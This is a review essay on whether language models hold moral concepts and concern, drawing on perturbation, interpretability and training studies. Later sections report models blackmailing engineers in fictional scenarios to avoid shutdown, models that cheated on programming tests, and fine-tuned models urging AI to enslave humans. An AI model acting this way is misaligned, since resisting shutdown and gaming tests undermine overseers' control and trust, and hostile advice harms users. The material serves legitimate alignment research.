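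Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases that rarely appear in their training data. One such case, according to OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This slightly resembles incest but raises different moral questions, so a model that treats the two alike may just be reacting to words associated with taboos. They also propose changing one detail of a case at a time. UAB, one co-author's university, quotes the paper as calling competence probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Their paper mainly proposes tests, but other researchers have run similar ones.

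### Shaming an elder and shaving him

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 short descriptions of good or bad conduct, changing few words but greatly altering the meaning. In one, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him; in the reworded version, he does it to *shave* him. The researchers had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also collected ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychological experiments.

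| Change in the description | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the lift door before an elderly neighbour → mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
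| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the changed descriptions much as it rated the originals. Across all 30 descriptions, its ratings moved by only 0.42 points on average, while people's moved by 2.20. Its ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people.

An associationist would say that GPT-4o-mini had linked cutting off an elder's beard with disapproval, and that changing one letter wasn't enough to break the link. A construal theorist would say that it hadn't understood what the man was doing. Both explanations describe a failure, so the result doesn't favor either theory as an account of *successful* moral judgment. It does show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people about familiar cases without having the concepts people use.

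The failure was only partial, however. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved by more than two points when the cats became rats. Llama's ratings moved by 1.18 points on average and CENTAUR's by 1.25, a little over half as far as people's. The correlations between their two sets of ratings were 0.80 and 0.83, which did not differ significantly from the human figure after correction for multiple comparisons. People are also an imperfect standard. They gave an average of 1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", so some of them may have read "into" as "across". All four models are now old, and Schröder and colleagues note that models have made fewer mistakes about negations and opposites as they have grown.

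### The same quarrel, retold

For the reverse test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used one AI model to rewrite the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts by hand, and both found that every one kept the central conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault.

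Small edits to a post, such as altering the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is about what one would expect from chance, since the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13% of cases when they judged the same post again. But retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

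Some of the changes could be reasonable, because the way a person tells a story is evidence about him. One man had tried to nudge his girlfriend away from Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but switched to blaming him when the rewriting replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong. A human listener might also be less sympathetic to someone so sure of himself. A verdict that depends on where the instructions are is much harder to excuse. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) similarly found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The paper concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not stand.

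Most of the instability in the Reddit study came from unclear cases. Rewriting changed a model's verdict 8.9% of the time when it had initially blamed only the other person, but 54.0% of the time when it had initially blamed nobody. A model could therefore judge clear wrongs fairly reliably and close calls almost arbitrarily. However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

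That last finding resembles the effect of passing moods on people, and associationists can explain both in the same way. But Roberts thinks people have construals despite their moods. So these results show that the models' judgments respond partly to the wrong things, but the models may still have some grasp of the right ones.

### Answering and noticing

Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about what models grasp. They reuse MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good moral analysis should cover. When models wrote ordinary answers to a sample of 100 dilemmas, the three leading models scored between 68 and 72% against the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write the lists themselves. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know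 a good deal more about moral considerations than their ordinary answers show.

This seems right about knowledge, but the test may be too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5%. A long list of things that might matter will include most of those that do. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations is a different ability from organizing them into a sensible answer, and the second is closer to practical wisdom.

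It is also different from noticing a wrong that nobody has mentioned. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations use prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and don't properly test whether a model recognizes that it needs more information. The experiments on psychopaths had much the same weakness. The student who explained the bribe well would also score well on MoReBench.

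One condition in the Reddit study comes closer to testing whether models notice a wrong without being asked to judge it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for a verdict, the models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they gave the models the same kind of story with no instructions, that share fell to 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. The models may have failed to notice the narrator's faults, or they may have noticed them and tactfully left them out. Hiding the wrong inside an unrelated task would help distinguish these explanations.

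Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before they answer, and changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of their verdicts. The researchers could read the reasoning of three of these models, and 45.8% of it included some checking of the conclusion. A model's verdicts agreed across all versions of the instructions on 37.9% of the dilemmas where it checked itself every time, and on 76.2% of those where it never did. Models checked more often on hard dilemmas, so this difference doesn't show that checking made the verdicts worse. But one model, QwQ-32B, kept writing "but wait" and reconsidering the alternatives without settling on a consistent view.

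### One mechanism for cruelty and bad manners

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of the concepts behind them, so some researchers have looked inside. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have any machinery specifically for morality. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". In other pairs the difference was a matter of prudence, manners, taste or evidence, as with greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the pairs, and 227 survived. The experiment then went as follows:

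1. The model reads the worse phrase, followed by "is morally" or just "is", and predicts the next word.
2. The researchers repeat this, but copy in the output of one *attention head* from a run on the better phrase. An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier words.
3. They record how far the prediction shifts from words like "wrong" towards words like "acceptable".
4. They do this for every head, and work out what share of the total shift each head accounts for.

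Liga and colleagues tested 14 openly available models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In each model, they had already identified the ten attention heads that best distinguished moral phrases from neutral ones in an earlier set. On the new pairs of phrases, these heads accounted for about the same share of the shift in moral cases as in cases of prudence, manners, taste or evidence (the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it). Removing the heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter in both moral and non-moral cases. So these models use largely the same parts to evaluate a moral wrong, such as mocking a child, and a breach of manners, such as snubbing a host.

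This result fits the associationist account. The heads behave rather like affect, a coarse signal of good or bad that can attach to anything. They were about as important even for phrases in which something good or bad happens to someone and nobody has done anything. But Liga and colleagues measured only how the models divided their predictions between approving and disapproving words, so the experiment can't show what distinguishes guilt from embarrassment. A construal theorist can also accept that people have a general capacity for evaluating things, provided that it isn't all they have.

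When Liga and colleagues asked what each pair was "a matter of", every model chose the same standard as the human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues also removed the internal signal that carries this information in eight of the models. In seven of these, the removal weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. The effect would probably be larger if seeing something *as* cruel were most of what makes a verdict negative. The result seems to fit slightly better with Hume's view, in which the thought and the feeling are separate but connected. However, these are small models completing phrases of about eight words, and a phrase like "mocking a crying child" doesn't require a model to keep track of a giver, a gift and a purpose.

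Liga and colleagues also found that a model's internal features are easy to mislabel. In one small Llama model, a set of features that seemed to be moral was mostly detecting the word "morally". The features were active on moral prompts (0.150 on average) and almost inactive on neutral ones (0.001). But when the researchers ended the neutral prompts with "morally", the activity rose to 0.096, and when they ended the moral prompts with "typically", it fell to 0.007.

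### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found patterns of internal activity, which they call emotion vectors, that correspond to particular emotion concepts. An emotion's vector becomes active when the model reads about a character who has that emotion. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds that the vectors track Claude's reaction to a situation as a user makes it more and more dangerous. When a user said that everything was terrible, a "loving" vector became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply.

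The vectors also affect what the model does. Those for pleasant emotions were more active for options the model preferred, and artificially strengthening them changed its preferences. This technique, called steering, gives much better evidence than a correlation would, because the experimenters changed the vector and kept the options the same.

An associationist would expect learned affect to look like this inside a model. The model acquired from experience, mostly of reading text, a state with a valence that inclines it towards some things and away from others. A construal theorist would point out that different emotions have different vectors, and that these respond to what is going on in a situation. A message about taking two tablets and one about taking forty can differ by a single word. If a fear vector is higher for forty, it is responding to the danger and not just to alarming vocabulary.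 So the study offers some evidence against a model with only pleasant and unpleasant states, though a Humean who allows feelings to depend on detailed thoughts can accept all of it.

But having a concept of fear is different from being afraid, and the same vectors respond to characters in stories. Anthropic suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology as a result. If so, the "loving" vector could be what a model needs to *write* a loving reply. Steering the vectors changes the model's own preferences, so they do more than describe other people, but this doesn't show that the sad user matters to the model. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Stanford's Luo Lab, adds that it is debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

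### The same code, written for a different reason

Training experiments test the claim about learning more directly, because researchers control the training data. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples didn't discuss ethics. Yet when the researchers asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including some recommending that AI enslave humans. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

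Their most useful comparison kept the insecure code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost none of the effect. Later in 2025, a group at Anthropic found something similar in models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The models also misbehaved in other ways, but much less if the training prompts had said the cheating was acceptable.

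These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens a link between a situation and an act, since the act was the same code each time. The training's effect on other behavior depended on whether the code amounted to betraying the user or helping her, as the construal account would predict. An associationist can answer that the requests also differed. In the texts a model learns from, people who secretly sabotage others' work also say other nasty things, while teachers of computer security mostly don't, so the training could have strengthened links to a whole type of character. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the links depend on something like the concept of a saboteur. Even then, a model that has learned what saboteurs are like may produce their opinions without wanting to harm anyone, as an actor can.

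Anthropic has also compared training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to train such behaviour out of Claude. Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the example responses to include deliberation about the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

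Anthropic also tried training the model on examples in which the assistant advised *users* who faced ethical dilemmas. These examples were much less like the test, but three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them improved the model as much as 84 million tokens of invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

Burnyeat's distinction between knowing that an act is right and understanding why seems relevant here. Training on examples of good conduct alone is a bit like telling a boy to share his sweets, and its effects didn't carry over well even to a very similar test. Training on advice to other people changed what the model did itself, which suggests that it had learned something general. A construal theorist can say that the model learned from the reasons in its training to see blackmail as a wrong, not just as something to avoid in certain kinds of story.

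A simpler explanation is that responses with deliberation contain more text about ethics, so the model gets more training from each example. The model may also learn to write about ethics before it acts, and it is unlikely to blackmail someone right after writing a paragraph that condemns blackmail. A useful control would use deliberation of the same length and equally pleasant tone, but with bad reasons for the same good conduct. If bad reasons worked just as well, the model would be learning little about why the conduct is good. The results also come from a company testing its own model.

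The experiments don't favour Roberts's view of how people or machines acquire concepts. The model learned from the reasons and from the examples by the same general kind of process, further training on text. If it came to understand why blackmail is wrong, that supports at least the broad form of the associationist's claim about learning, but counts against the idea that such learning produces only bare links.

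### Concepts without established concern

A system with concerns should show some stability in what it treats as worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a minimal form of this stability, called transitivity. If a model treats hurting someone's body as worse than insulting a holy site, and insulting the holy site as worse than betraying a friend, it should also treat hurting someone's body as worse than betraying a friend. Without transitivity, the three wrongs can't be ranked consistently.

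Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories in which people violated different moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care. Each model had to choose the worse violation in 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the model's most likely answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets fitted decisively, with a probability of at least 90% for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

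The effect of order was worse. Presenting the same pairs the other way round changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking put physical harm first among the wrongs in the original order and second to last in the reversed order. Averaging all the results hid these changes. Four of the five models then seemed to have sensible and very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but for at least three of them the average ranking matched none of the individual rankings.

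This is evidence against a settled order of concern in these models, though it isn't conclusive. Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of each model's first token and switched off extended reasoning, so they measured something like a snap answer. People's moral choices also depend to some extent on the order of presentation, and this isn't taken to show that people care about nothing. Passing the test wouldn't establish concern either, since a program that ranked wrongs alphabetically would also be perfectly transitive.

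It is clearer how researchers could establish that a model has concepts. They could combine the two methods. First, they could change only who wronged whom, or only why the employer gave the watch, and check that the model's verdict changes accordingly. They could then find the part of the model that represents the gift's purpose, copy its activity from the bribe case into the innocent one, and see whether the verdict, explanation and advice all change together while the model still describes the watch correctly. If both steps worked, that would be very good evidence that the model represents the gift *as* a bribe and uses that representation. Existing experiments have done parts of this, but mostly with short phrases or with emotions in general.

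The same methods don't work as well for concern. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so we would expect good answers whether or not the model cares, much as prisoners hoping for release had a reason to condemn everything on the list. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Looking inside the model helps only partly, because steering an emotion vector shows what is moving the model's preferences at the moment, but not whether it would keep protecting the colleague's wages if this meant giving something else up, or if somebody told it to stop.

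*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that current models lack moral competence, if competence requires motivation and concern for others. That may well be true, but unstable answers to questions about strangers don't prove it. A more informative test would be to give a system an ordinary payroll job, leave the missing wages for it to find, and see whether it still tried to get the colleague her money as the downsides of doing so grew and the instructions changed.
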